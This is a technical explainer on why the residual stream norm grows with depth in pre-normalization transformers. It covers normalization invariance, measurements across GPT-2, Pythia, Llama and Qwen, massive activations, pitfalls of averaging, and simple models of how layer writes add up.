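# Growth of the residual stream norm with depth in pre-normalization transformers

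## The residual stream and how its size is measured

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers before predicting the next token. Each layer adds a vector to the token's current vector rather than replacing it, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream.

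In most pre-normalization transformers, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, it grows by about 4.5% per layer over most of the network. Each layer works from a rescaled copy of the stream, so this growth has no direct effect on what the next layer receives. But it affects the relative influence of each new addition to the stream, and how large a vector a researcher has to add to change the model's behaviour.

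Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the token's original vector (its embedding) and the outputs of all the layers so far. They say a layer "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it. A write is the vector that a layer or part of a layer adds to the stream.

### The update

Each layer holds two sublayers. The attention block brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small feedforward network) works on each position by itself. In a pre-normalization transformer, or Pre-LN for short, both follow the same rule:

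x ← x + f(Norm(x))

Here x is the stream, f is the sublayer, and Norm rescales a vector to a fixed length. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) writes a whole layer as two such steps. The attention block computes a = Attention(Norm(h)) from the stream h, the MLP block computes m = MLP(Norm(h + a)), and the next layer receives h + a + m. These normalizations change only the copy of the stream that enters each sublayer and leave the running sum as it is. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) also includes a final normalization in the Pre-LN design, which rescales the finished stream just before the prediction.

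A stream of width four illustrates this. Let h = (3, 3, −3, −3). Its Euclidean length, or norm, is √(9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 6, and normalization turns it into (1, 1, −1, −1). Suppose the attention block reads this normalized vector and writes (1, −1, 1, −1), which has norm 2. The stream becomes (4, 2, −2, −4), with norm √40, or about 6.32. The MLP block then reads a normalized copy of the new stream. If it writes (0, 2, −2, 0), which has norm about 2.83, the layer ends with (4, 4, −4, −4), which has norm 8.

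The growth rate of this layer, the stream's norm after it divided by the norm before it, is 8/6, or about 1.33. Most real layers grow the stream far less. The two writes add up to (1, 1, −1, −1), which has norm 2, less than the norm of the MLP write alone, because the writes partly cancel. Csordás and colleagues measure the relative contribution, the norm of a write divided by the norm of the stream it joins, for the whole layer, for attention, and for the MLP. In the example, these are 2/6 = 0.33, 0.33, and 2.83/6.32 = 0.45. The sublayer figures do not sum to the layer figure, so comparing two papers requires checking which version each one plots.

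Other designs put the normalization elsewhere. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) sorts designs by whether they normalize the sublayer's input, its output, or the stream after the addition.

- Post-LN, the arrangement of the original 2017 transformer, normalizes the sum: x ← Norm(x + f(x)).
- Peri-LN normalizes a sublayer's input and its output but leaves the sum alone: x ← x + Norm(f(Norm(x))).

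### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and the scale that sublayers cannot see

Two versions of Norm are in common use. The older is LayerNorm, from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. For a vector x whose coordinates have mean μ and standard deviation σ,

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + b

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The gain γ is a learned multiplier for each coordinate, and b is a learned offset. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean and the offset:

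RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/rms(x), with rms(x) = √(average of the squared coordinates)

They hypothesized that LayerNorm succeeds because of the rescaling and that the centring contributes little. On English–German translation with a recurrent network, RMSNorm scored 22.4 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations) on the 2014 test set, compared with 22.6 for LayerNorm and 21.7 for no normalization. A thousand training steps took 501 seconds with RMSNorm and 665 with LayerNorm. Csordás and colleagues note that RMSNorm has since replaced LayerNorm in most language models.

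Before gain and offset are applied, LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ only in that LayerNorm first subtracts the mean. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that this subtraction removes the part of x along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). LayerNorm then rescales the rest to length √d, where d is the width, while RMSNorm rescales x itself to length √d. The two rescaled vectors are identical when the mean of x is already zero.

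Now multiply x by a positive constant c. The mean becomes cμ and the standard deviation cσ, so

(cx − cμ)/(cσ) = (x − μ)/σ

and c has vanished. RMSNorm behaves the same way, because rms(cx) = c · rms(x). Both original papers prove this property. For a Pre-LN transformer it means that a sublayer reads the same vector, and therefore produces the same write, whatever the length of the stream. Attention also reads other positions, but normalization acts on each position separately, so every position could have its own constant and the write would still not change.

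The invariance holds only for the first sublayer that reads the rescaled stream. If the example stream is doubled to (6, 6, −6, −6), the attention block still reads (1, 1, −1, −1) and writes (1, −1, 1, −1), but that write is now a sixth of the stream's length instead of a third. The result is (7, 5, −5, −7), which is not a multiple of (4, 2, −2, −4), so the MLP block reads a new direction. Doubling the stream halfway through a network therefore changes what the later layers compute.

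The invariance does not extend to the weights. Ba and colleagues point out that rescaling the weights does change the output when normalization is applied only to the input, before the weights. Pre-LN normalizes in this way, so doubling the matrix that produces a sublayer's output doubles its write, ignoring any offset. A sublayer's write can therefore depend on its own parameters and on the direction of the streams it reads, but not on their length. If deeper layers write longer vectors, the cause must be the parameters or the directions.

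The cancellation of c is only approximate, because implementations add a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) includes ε in its formulas. The length of the normalized vector is then √d multiplied by √(σ²/(σ² + ε)), which is slightly less than √d. With ε at 0.00001, a common setting, and a variance of 1, the difference is about five parts in a million. It would matter only if the stream's variance were near ε.

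Interpretability tools such as TransformerLens often multiply the gain into the weight matrix that follows it and remove the all-ones component from the matrices that write to the stream. They do this because neither step changes a LayerNorm model's predictions and both simplify the algebra, as the library's notes, *further comments*, explain. After these steps, the norm of a matrix that reads from the stream depends on both gain and weight, and the norm of a matrix that writes to it is no larger than that of the stored matrix. A trend with depth in these norms may therefore come from the gains, the weights or both. The division by σ cannot be multiplied into a fixed matrix because σ differs from token to token. Elhage and colleagues call it a variable scaling and leave it out of their analysis.

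### Norm, standard deviation and variance

Papers on this subject report the size of the stream in several units. For a vector of width d with mean zero, they convert as follows:

norm = √d × standard deviation, and norm² = d × variance

If the mean μ of the stream's components is not zero, norm² = d × (variance + μ²), so the norm is √d times the rms rather than √d times the standard deviation. TransformerLens centres the matrices that write to the stream in LayerNorm models, which makes the mean zero and the conversion between norm and standard deviation exact. The stream of an RMSNorm model may have a nonzero mean, so the rms is the safe quantity for those models.

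GPT-2 XL has width 1,600, so its norms are √1,600 = 40 times its standard deviations. The table uses an illustrative stream norm of 200 and a growth factor of 1.045 per layer.

| Quantity | Value at norm 200 | Growth per layer | Layers needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 200 | 1.045 | about 16 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 1.045 | about 16 |
| Variance | 25 | 1.092 | about 8 |

If the norm of the residual stream grows by 4.5% per layer, its variance grows by 9.2%, so the reported growth rate depends on which one a paper plots. Everett's analysis of untrained networks gives the same result both ways, with the squared norm growing in proportion to the number of layers and the norm in proportion to the square root of that number. Norms cannot be compared directly between models of different width because they include a factor of √d, where d is the width. In the smallest GPT-2, which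 has a width of 768, a norm of 200 corresponds to a standard deviation of 7.2. Growth rates do not have this problem because the factor cancels.

Some papers measure single coordinates instead. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) studies massive activations, which are extremely large coordinates that appear at a few token positions, often the first. It distinguishes the size of one coordinate, the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median one, and the rms of the whole vector. Only the rms can be converted to a norm. Over training, the ratio may rise while the largest coordinate shrinks, because the median shrinks faster.

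There is also a structural reason to measure the stream's size by its norm. Elhage and colleagues observe that, normalization aside, rotating the entire stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. Such a rotation can greatly change any single coordinate but does not change the norm.

### How normalization responds to a small change

Much of growth's effect on a network follows from one formula for how the normalized vector changes when a small vector is added to the stream. With all gains at one, RMSNorm is N(x) = √d · x/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the norm. A small vector δ added to x can be split into a part along x and a part perpendicular to it.

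The part along x only makes x longer or shorter, and N does not respond to length, so this part has no effect. The perpendicular part, call it p, turns x slightly. By Pythagoras the new length is √(‖x‖² + ‖p‖²), which differs from ‖x‖ only by a term of order ‖p‖² and so drops out for small changes. What remains is a change of √d · p/‖x‖ in the normalized vector. In matrix form, with u = x/‖x‖ as the direction of the stream and I as the identity matrix,

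J = (√d/‖x‖) · (I − uuᵀ)

This is the Jacobian of RMSNorm, the matrix that turns a small change δ in the input x into the resulting change in the output. Everett gives it in the same form. The factor √d/‖x‖ equals 1/rms(x), and the bracketed matrix removes the component of δ parallel to x. The same formula applies to LayerNorm after subtracting the mean from both x and δ. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) writes RMSNorm with gains as diag(γ) times x/rms(x), so its Jacobian is diag(γ)J.

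In the example, x = (3, 3, −3, −3) has an rms of 3. Adding (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3), which is perpendicular to x, changes each coordinate of the normalized vector by about 0.1. If x is twice as long, the same addition changes each coordinate by about 0.05. Adding (0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3), which is parallel to x, doesn't change the normalized vector at either length.

For most purposes, dividing by the norm matters much more than deleting the component along the stream. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, a random direction has on average 1/1,600 of its squared length along the stream, so the deletion removes very little. *Observable Propagation* (2023), an interpretability paper, relies on this to approximate gradients through LayerNorm using only the scaling factor and the weights. Everett tested the effect of the deletion in untrained feedforward residual networks that normalize after the addition,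 comparing RMSNorm with a variant that rescales identically but omits the deletion from its derivative. The effective rank of the input–output Jacobian, roughly the number of directions in which a change to the input still reaches the output, differed between the two by at most 0.4% of the full rank. However, a trained layer's write is not random, and if it lies mostly along the stream, the deletion removes most of its immediate effect on the next sublayer.

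Gradients pass backward through the transpose of the same matrix, so they are also scaled by 1/rms(x). McClendon and colleagues checked this at a token carrying a massive activation by removing large coordinates one at a time. The product of gradient norm and rms stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. This agrees with the calculus, but it is a weak test because removing the massive activation changed the rms by only about 5%. They conclude that a large stream has almost no effect in the forward pass but matters in the backward pass. This is right about the next block's input, but it understates the forward effect on later blocks, because each later block's output changes the direction of a larger stream less.

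The formula is accurate only for small changes, and some additions to the stream are not small. Adding a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the stream moves the normalized vector by almost exactly the predicted 0.1√d. Adding one as long as the stream turns the normalized vector by 45 degrees and moves it by 0.77√d, while the formula gives √d. Adding one ten times as long moves it by 1.34√d, while the formula gives 10√d. The movement from a perpendicular addition is always less than √2 · √d.

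## How the norm changes with depth in trained models

The figure of 4.5% per layer for GPT-2 XL comes from measurements made in 2023 on a few dozen prompts. GPT-4 wrote most of the prompts to resemble text in GPT-2's training data, and people wrote a few. For each prompt, the measurements give the norm of the residual stream at every layer and token position except the first (position 0), where the norm follows a very different curve.

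From layer 5 to layer 41, the middle three quarters of the network, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer, for a total factor of 1.045³⁶, or about 4.9. This growth is close to exponential, so it forms a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Each token after the first also has its own nearly straight line, so averaging does not create the pattern. The norm grows much faster in the first few layers, before the ratio of each layer's norm to the previous layer's falls to slightly above 1 and stays there.

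### GPT-2, OPT and the EleutherAI models

The same measurements cover a range of open models. In most of them, the norm grows almost exponentially over long stretches of layers. These include the larger GPT-2 models and OPT, which Meta released in 2022.

The smallest GPT-2 models do not fit this description because their growth rate rises with depth. The curves for GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of it, bend upward even on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of GPT-2 small's stream grows from about 2 at layer 0 to nearly 16 at layer 11, an average increase of about 20% per layer. Some of the difference from GPT-2 XL may come from depth alone, since a 12-layer model has few middle layers and its first and last layers strongly affect any fit.

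Another exception to the pattern is that the norm falls in the last layers of some models from EleutherAI, the research group behind GPT-Neo and Pythia. This is surprising because a layer that cancels part of the stream has to write a vector of the right absolute length, but its normalized input doesn't include the stream's length. The length at a given layer may be predictable enough for the model to learn it during training, so that later layers could cancel earlier writes fairly accurately.

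A commenter on the measurements suspected that the tokenizer and the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each token, caused the declines instead. The commenter suspected this because the declines all occur in the last two layers, just before the unembedding, and because Pythia uses a different tokenizer from GPT-2 and OPT and has more embedding parameters than OPT models of the same size. But the commenter also expected some effect in the first layer, where there is little sign of one. Neither the commenter nor the people who made the measurements tested the idea. It also fits Pythia better than GPT-Neo, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer.

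### Llama, Qwen and Gemma

The evidence for newer models is broader but less precise. Csordás and colleagues plot the norm for Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and for Qwen 3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion, mostly on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They describe the growth in Llama 3.1 70B as rapid but do not fit a rate. They also find that the writes of the Llama models shrink relative to the stream around the middle of the network. Growth does not necessarily slow there, because around the same point the writes stop partly cancelling the stream and start to reinforce it, so a smaller write can produce as much growth as before.

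*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives numbers for three models:

| Model | Growth over the layers analysed | Growth factor per layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 | 1.111 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 | 1.077 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 | 1.326 |

The two columns can't both describe the whole network. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and growth of 32.6% at every layer would multiply the norm by about 26,000. At that rate, the norm would grow by a factor of 4.4 in only about five layers. In GPT-2 small, growth of 11.1% per layer would be too slow, since it would take about 14 layers to reach a factor of 4.3 and the model has 12. The per-layer factors are probably rates at particular layers, or between layers some distance apart. Comparing 1.326 for Qwen with 1.045 for GPT-2 XL therefore doesn't show that Qwen's stream grows seven times as fast.

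Models also differ in how large the stream starts out. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measures the mean norm at five layers of each of three models, stopping before the final layers. Across those layers, the norm grows by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J (another EleutherAI model), 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama, but at each layer it is between 4.8 and 20.1 times as large in GPT-J and Pythia as in Llama. Width cannot explain this gap, because norms scale with the square root of width, and even a factor of 4.8 would require one model to be 23 times as wide as the other.

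*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the first and last layers change the norm a lot and the middle layers change it little. The first and last layers also turn the stream by close to 90 degrees, while the middle layers turn it much less. The small norm changes in the middle layers are compatible with GPT-2 XL, where growth of 4.5% per layer is tiny compared with the jump in the first few layers but compounds to a factor of 4.9.

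In the larger GPT-2 models, including GPT-2 XL, and in OPT, the norm grows almost exponentially over long stretches of layers. It grows faster than exponentially in GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2, and in some GPT-Neo and Pythia models it shrinks at the end. For Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2, the published figures show that the norm grows, but not that it grows at a constant rate. Srivastava and Kanan (2026) write in *LayerRoPE* that norms often grow by several orders of magnitude between the embedding and the final layers, far more than the growth for ordinary tokens in any of the measurements above. Part of the gap probably comes from a few unusual tokens.

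### The first token

In GPT-2 XL, the software used for the 2023 measurements puts an end-of-text marker at position 0. The norm there rises sharply in the early layers to far above that of every other token, then stays roughly flat until it falls after layer 35. Padding tokens, which are added to shorter prompts to make all prompts in a batch the same length, follow a similar curve.

Predictability explains the fall in norm at the end, but not the rise. A token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Position 0 has no earlier tokens, so if it always holds the same marker, its stream is identical in every prompt. Padding positions don't attend to the prompt either, so apart from their position they are also the same each time. The model can therefore learn the vector's exact length at each layer and add the opposite vector when needed.

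The rise comes from massive activations. McClendon and colleagues quote a common definition, under which a coordinate is massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. A few such coordinates can account for nearly all of a vector's norm. For example, a vector with 4,096 coordinates of size 1 has a norm of 64, and changing one of those coordinates to 1,000 raises the norm to about 1,002.

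Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace where these values come from in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early sublayers write them into the stream. The layers in between write values two to three orders of magnitude smaller to the same coordinates, so the large values persist simply because nothing removes them. Near the end, one or more sublayers write values of about the same size and opposite sign, and the token returns to a normal scale. Converted from sublayers to layers, the positions in four Qwen models are:

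| Model | Layers | Large values appear | Large values disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

This is the same rise, plateau and fall as at position 0 of GPT-2 XL. The late cancellation also supports the predictability explanation. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that in Qwen3-4B, once the massive activation has appeared at one layer, the token's vector keeps almost the same length through the middle layers and points in almost the same direction whatever the input. The vector that a late layer has to cancel is therefore nearly fixed.

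In all four Qwen models the values first appear in an MLP block. The MLP blocks of modern models multiply two linear functions of their input together, so their output can grow with the square of the input. Sun and colleagues show that for a few output coordinates in Llama 2 7B, a single direction dominates this product. The output is then approximately

λ(s · x)²

where x is the normalized input, s is a direction of length 1, and λ is a large constant. Doubling the part of x along s quadruples the output. Most tokens have little along s and get an ordinary output. The affected coordinates all share nearly the same s, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

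*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler trigger, in which massive activations appear once a single coordinate of the MLP's input passes a certain value. The two accounts would agree if s lay mostly along one coordinate. Under either account, the norm of the residual stream does not help trigger the jump, because the MLP receives a normalized vector.

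Tokens other than the first can also be affected. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tracks all eight tokens of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through several models. The largest values concentrate at "Summer" and at the first period. Both are attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention although they carry little relevant content. An attention head's weights must sum to one, so some tokens must receive weight even when none are relevant. The first token is well suited to this role because every later token can attend to it.

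How the largest activation changes with depth varies by model family. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) compares 24 models and describes two patterns. In Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, the largest activation jumps early and then stays high. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, it climbs more smoothly and often peaks in the later layers. The classification was made by eye. It also concerns peak values, so a smooth climb in Gemma's largest activation is not evidence that the norm of its ordinary tokens grows exponentially.

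### How massive activations arise in training

McClendon and colleagues studied their own models, the main one with 51 million parameters, and saved checkpoints from the training of Pythia. They found that architecture does not determine which coordinates become massive. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest coordinate is number 207 with one random seed and number 263 with another. Three training runs of Pythia-410m have no coordinate in common among their top three. The choice settles early in training, though, and in Pythia-410m the final top three coordinates are already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

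One explanation for why a large norm would be useful at the attention sink comes from the backward pass. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their gradients add up there. Because gradients scale with 1/rms, a larger norm keeps the total down. This argument gives a minimum useful norm but no maximum.

Weight decay appears to limit this growth. It shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, so the weights that write a massive activation have to grow fast enough to offset the shrinkage. McClendon and colleagues took a checkpoint from near the peak and continued training with and without decay. The median size of the coordinates kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. The massive activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off without falling. Its peak size was roughly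 proportional to one over the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak.

This account depends on how the optimizer, AdamW, rescales gradients. In their measurements, the raw gradients that push the relevant weights to grow correspond to a rate of about 0.0001, too small to overcome the decay coefficient of 0.01. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which greatly amplifies gradients that are small and persistent. After this step, the push exceeds the decay. It remains unexplained why some large coordinates survive and others collapse, since the push on the two groups overlaps.

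All of this concerns growth over training steps. It helps explain the height of the norm plateau at a sink token in the finished model, but it explains little of the steady growth in ordinary tokens' norms from layer to layer.

### Document boundaries and ordinary tokens

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs*, measured the residual stream separately at document-boundary tokens and ordinary tokens. They trained a nine-layer model to imitate Qwen3-8B, starting with three layers and adding three more in each of two later phases. In the Pre-LN version, the rms of the stream rose during training from 119 to 425 at boundary tokens and from 7.1 to 11.5 at ordinary tokens, so the ratio between them grew from about 17 to 37.

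This comparison is across training phases, so it gives no growth rate per layer, and it comes from one small model and one random seed. It does show how a summary statistic can mislead. Over the same training, the standard deviation of rms across tokens, measured after the first three layers, rose from 5.81 to 19.98, while most tokens changed by a factor of 1.6. Someone who saw only the standard deviation could conclude that the whole stream was becoming unstable.

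### What an average hides

Suppose 999 tokens in 1,000 have norm 1 and the remaining one has norm 100. The mean squared norm is

(999 × 1² + 1 × 100²) / 1,000 = 10.999

which is about 11 times its value without the outlier. Other averages react very differently to the same token:

| Statistic | Ordinary tokens only | With one outlier in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared norm | 1 | 11.0 |
| Square root of the mean squared norm | 1 | 3.3 |
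| Mean norm | 1 | 1.1 |
| Median norm | 1 | 1 |

The outlier also distorts the measured growth rate. If the ordinary tokens grow by 4.5% per layer for 36 layers, from 1 to about 4.9, while the outlier stays at 100, as a sink token does in the middle of a network, the mean squared norm rises from 11.0 to 33.8. Its square root grows by a factor of only 1.75, or 1.6% per layer. The mean norm grows by 4.3% per layer, which is closer to the ordinary tokens' rate. In the early layers, where the outlier jumps from an ordinary size to 100, the outlier instead inflates the growth rate, and a plot would show a burst of growth that almost no token undergoes.

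Prompt length also affects the mean norm, because every prompt has only one first token. In a prompt of 100 tokens, a first token with 100 times the usual norm nearly doubles the mean norm. In a prompt of 10 tokens, it raises the mean norm about 11-fold and the mean squared norm about 1,000-fold. Two researchers could therefore get different curves from the same model by using prompts of different lengths.

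The 2023 curves leave out position 0, which removes the largest outlier, and the token-by-token lines for GPT-2 XL confirm that its growth is not an artefact. The figures in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* appear to come from the last token of each prompt, which would also avoid this outlier. Massive activations are more likely to distort the norm curves that Csordás and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, because both families have them and the paper describes no step that removes the first token. The growth factors in *Intrinsic Structure* carry the same risk because they are not broken down by token. The claim of growth by several orders of magnitude in *LayerRoPE* is also hard to interpret, because Srivastava and Kanan count massive activations as one form of that growth.

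Even the late declines in GPT-Neo and Pythia could partly be an averaging effect. McClendon and colleagues found that the sink's position varies between training runs, so excluding position 0 may leave some massive activations in the average. When the last layers cancel these activations, the average norm falls even if the norms of ordinary tokens do not. Plotting the median norm for these models would test this.

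## How adding layer outputs makes the norm grow

How much a write lengthens the stream depends on its size and its direction. If x is the stream and w is the write, the squared norm of their sum is

‖x + w‖² = ‖x‖² + 2(x · w) + ‖w‖²

where x · w is the dot product. Let r be the relative contribution, ‖w‖/‖x‖. Let c be the cosine of the angle between write and stream, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. Dividing by ‖x‖² and taking the square root gives the growth rate:

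g = √(1 + 2rc + r²)

The width-four example from the first section can serve as a check. The attention write was orthogonal to the stream and had r = 0.33, so g = √1.11, or 1.054. The MLP write had r and c both equal to 0.447, so g = √1.6, or 1.265. The product of these two rates is 1.33, the growth rate of the whole layer.

### How large a write has to be

Solving the formula for r gives the relative contribution that a chosen growth rate requires:

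r = √(c² + g² − 1) − c

For GPT-2 XL's rate of 1.045, the results are:

| Cosine between write and stream | Relative contribution needed |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.42 |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 |
| 1 (parallel) | 0.045 |

Even a slight alignment makes a large difference. At a cosine of 0.1, the two vectors are 84 degrees apart, yet the alignment term 2rc contributes 0.044 to the squared growth rate, almost as much as the 0.048 from r². A cosine of 0.1 is also unlikely to arise by chance, because the cosine between two random directions in 1,600 dimensions is typically around 1/√1,600, or 0.025, in magnitude.

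The parallel case sets the minimum. The people who made the 2023 measurements of GPT-2 XL proved this for a layer with two sublayers. If a and m are the attention and MLP writes, and x is the stream at the start of the layer, then

g − 1 ≤ (‖a‖ + ‖m‖)/‖x‖

By the triangle inequality, the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. If a layer multiplies the stream's norm by 1.045, the norms of its attention and MLP outputs must therefore add up to at least 4.5% of the stream's norm before the layer. They probably add up to much more, because the minimum requires both outputs to point in exactly the same direction as the stream. If the two outputs have equal norms and are orthogonal to the stream and to each other, each norm must be about 21% of the stream's.

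The writes in GPT-2 XL must, on the whole, point partly along the stream. The same researchers first expected them to behave like independent random vectors, so that variances would add. To test this, they used the measured sizes of the stream and of each write to compute how large the stream would become if the two were uncorrelated. The predicted growth was far too small. When they instead assumed that each write was parallel to the stream, the predicted growth was far too large. They did not measure the cosine itself, so it is unclear which row of the table comes closest.

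Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues also found a positive covariance between the write and the stream in all their experiments on other models. But the covariance isn't always positive, since Csordás and colleagues found writes that partly cancel the stream in the first half of the Llama models.

A layer's write shortens the stream only if the cosine c between them is below −r/2, where r is the write's length divided by the stream's, so a slightly negative cosine can still lengthen the stream. For a write 30% as long as the stream, the cosine must be below −0.15, which is six times the typical size for random directions. A layer whose writes are unrelated to the stream's direction will therefore lengthen the stream, and a layer can shorten it only by systematically cancelling part of it.

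### Three regimes over many layers

How much the norm grows over many layers depends on how the size of the layer outputs changes with depth and on their direction relative to the stream. Three simple cases cover most of the theory.

- **Constant, orthogonal writes.** Each write adds the same amount to the squared norm, so the squared norm grows linearly and the norm grows with the square root of depth.
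- **Constant, parallel writes.** Each write adds the same amount to the norm itself, so the norm grows linearly and the variance quadratically.
- **Writes proportional to the stream.** If r and c stay the same from layer to layer, so does g, and the norm grows exponentially.

If the stream starts near zero, its norm at layer l is proportional to √l with orthogonal writes and to l with parallel writes. From layer 5 to layer 41, the norm therefore grows by a factor of √(41/5), or about 2.9, in the orthogonal case and 41/5, or 8.2, in the parallel case. Exponential growth at a rate of 1.045 per layer gives a factor of about 4.9, between the two.

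These totals aren't enough to identify the regime. A real stream doesn't start at zero, and the size of the writes isn't known in advance, so any of the three cases can produce a 4.9-fold rise. In the next table, the norm is 1 at layer 5, and the writes are sized so that all three curves reach 4.9 at layer 41.

| Writes | Norm at layer 23 | Growth from layer 5 to 6 | Growth from layer 40 to 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
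| Constant, orthogonal | 3.5 | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| Constant, parallel | 2.9 | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Proportional to the stream | 2.2 | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The curves start and end at the same points but have very different shapes. With constant writes, the growth rate falls steadily because each write is added to a stream with a larger norm. GPT-2 XL's growth rate stays roughly level across these layers, which fits only the last row. The three curves are much harder to tell apart over a handful of layers, where they are all close to straight lines.

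Real writes may also be constant in size and only slightly aligned with the stream, in which case the norm starts out close to the square-root curve and later grows linearly. Each write adds ‖w‖² to the squared norm from its own length and 2c‖x‖‖w‖ from its alignment, and only the alignment term increases as the stream's norm grows. With a cosine of c = 0.1 and a stream that starts at zero, the alignment term becomes the larger one after 16 writes. Alignment therefore speeds up the norm's growth, but cannot make it exponential if the writes stay constant in size.

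### Untrained networks

An untrained Pre-LN network is close to the first regime. Its weights are random, so each sublayer's output is nearly orthogonal to the stream. Normalization gives every sublayer an input of the same size, so the outputs are about equally large at every depth.

Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024), in *u-μP*, a method for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones, describe the growth with a recursion. If σₗ is the standard deviation of the stream after sublayer l, and sₗ is that of the sublayer's write, then

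σₗ² = σₗ₋₁² + sₗ²

The stream therefore grows at every step, however small the writes are. If the embedding and all the writes have the same standard deviation, the write of sublayer l has a relative contribution of 1/√l. In a network with 96 sublayers, like GPT-2 XL, the last write would then be about 10% as large as the stream and would lengthen it by only 0.5%.

Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, work out how large the writes are. For an MLP block of the usual shape, whose hidden layer is four times as wide as the stream, the variance of the write is approximately

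2d²v₁v₂/(1 − p)

where d is the width of the stream, v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the weights in the block's two matrices, and p is the dropout rate (the share of values that training randomly sets to zero). Xavier initialization, a common scheme, sets the variance of each matrix's weights to 2 divided by the sum of its input and output sizes. Without dropout, each MLP block then adds a variance of 0.32.

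The attention write also depends on the correlation between tokens. An untrained attention block roughly averages the vectors at many positions. Unrelated vectors mostly cancel in this average, so the write is small unless the vectors are similar. With Xavier initialization and no dropout, the variance of the write approximately equals the correlation between tokens.

Applied layer by layer, these formulas predict that the variance grows linearly with depth. Kedia and colleagues found this linear growth in an untrained 192-layer network. Their whole-model predictions, which also covered gradients, were off by 6.8% on average, and they report errors within 10% for networks of up to 768 layers.

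They also claim that the linear estimate still holds approximately after training, and show a 48-layer Pre-LN model whose variance fits it after 100,000 steps. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-2 XL, which has the same number of layers. Its variance rises by a factor of about 24 from layer 5 to layer 41. Linear growth would put half of that rise in the first half of those layers, but only about a sixth occurs there. Their evidence for the 48-layer Pre-LN model is a plot without a fitted rate, so it's difficult to judge how closely the variance matches the estimate. If the match is close, training does not always produce exponential growth, though in other Pre-LN models the variance changes from linear to exponential growth during training.

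Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, use the square-root law to argue that training should push later layers to produce larger outputs. If L layers have each added an independent vector of norm 1, the stream has a norm of about √L. The next layer's output must then also have a norm of about √L to influence the stream effectively, for example by overwriting what is there. They trained a standard GPT model with 0.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and found that deeper layers received streams with larger norms.

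Taken literally, this argument predicts far too much growth. If every layer wrote an orthogonal vector as long as the stream, the squared norm would double with each layer. The norm would grow by 41% per layer, or by a factor of about 262,000 over 36 layers. A weaker version of the argument, in which each layer needs to write some fixed fraction of the stream's norm, is more plausible. A fraction of 0.30 gives GPT-2 XL's growth rate if the writes are orthogonal to the stream, and a smaller fraction is enough if they are partly aligned with it. But the argument doesn't determine the fraction, so it can't predict the growth rate.

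### Why exponential growth needs larger writes

Without normalization, exponential growth would be expected. For a fixed attention pattern, attention is a linear function of the vectors it reads, so doubling those vectors would double its output. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*. They assume no normalization, weights that preserve variance, and layer outputs that are only weakly correlated with the stream, and show that each layer then multiplies the stream's variance by the same factor, which is greater than 1. With a factor of 1.092, the norm would grow by 4.5% per layer even if the weights did not get larger with depth.

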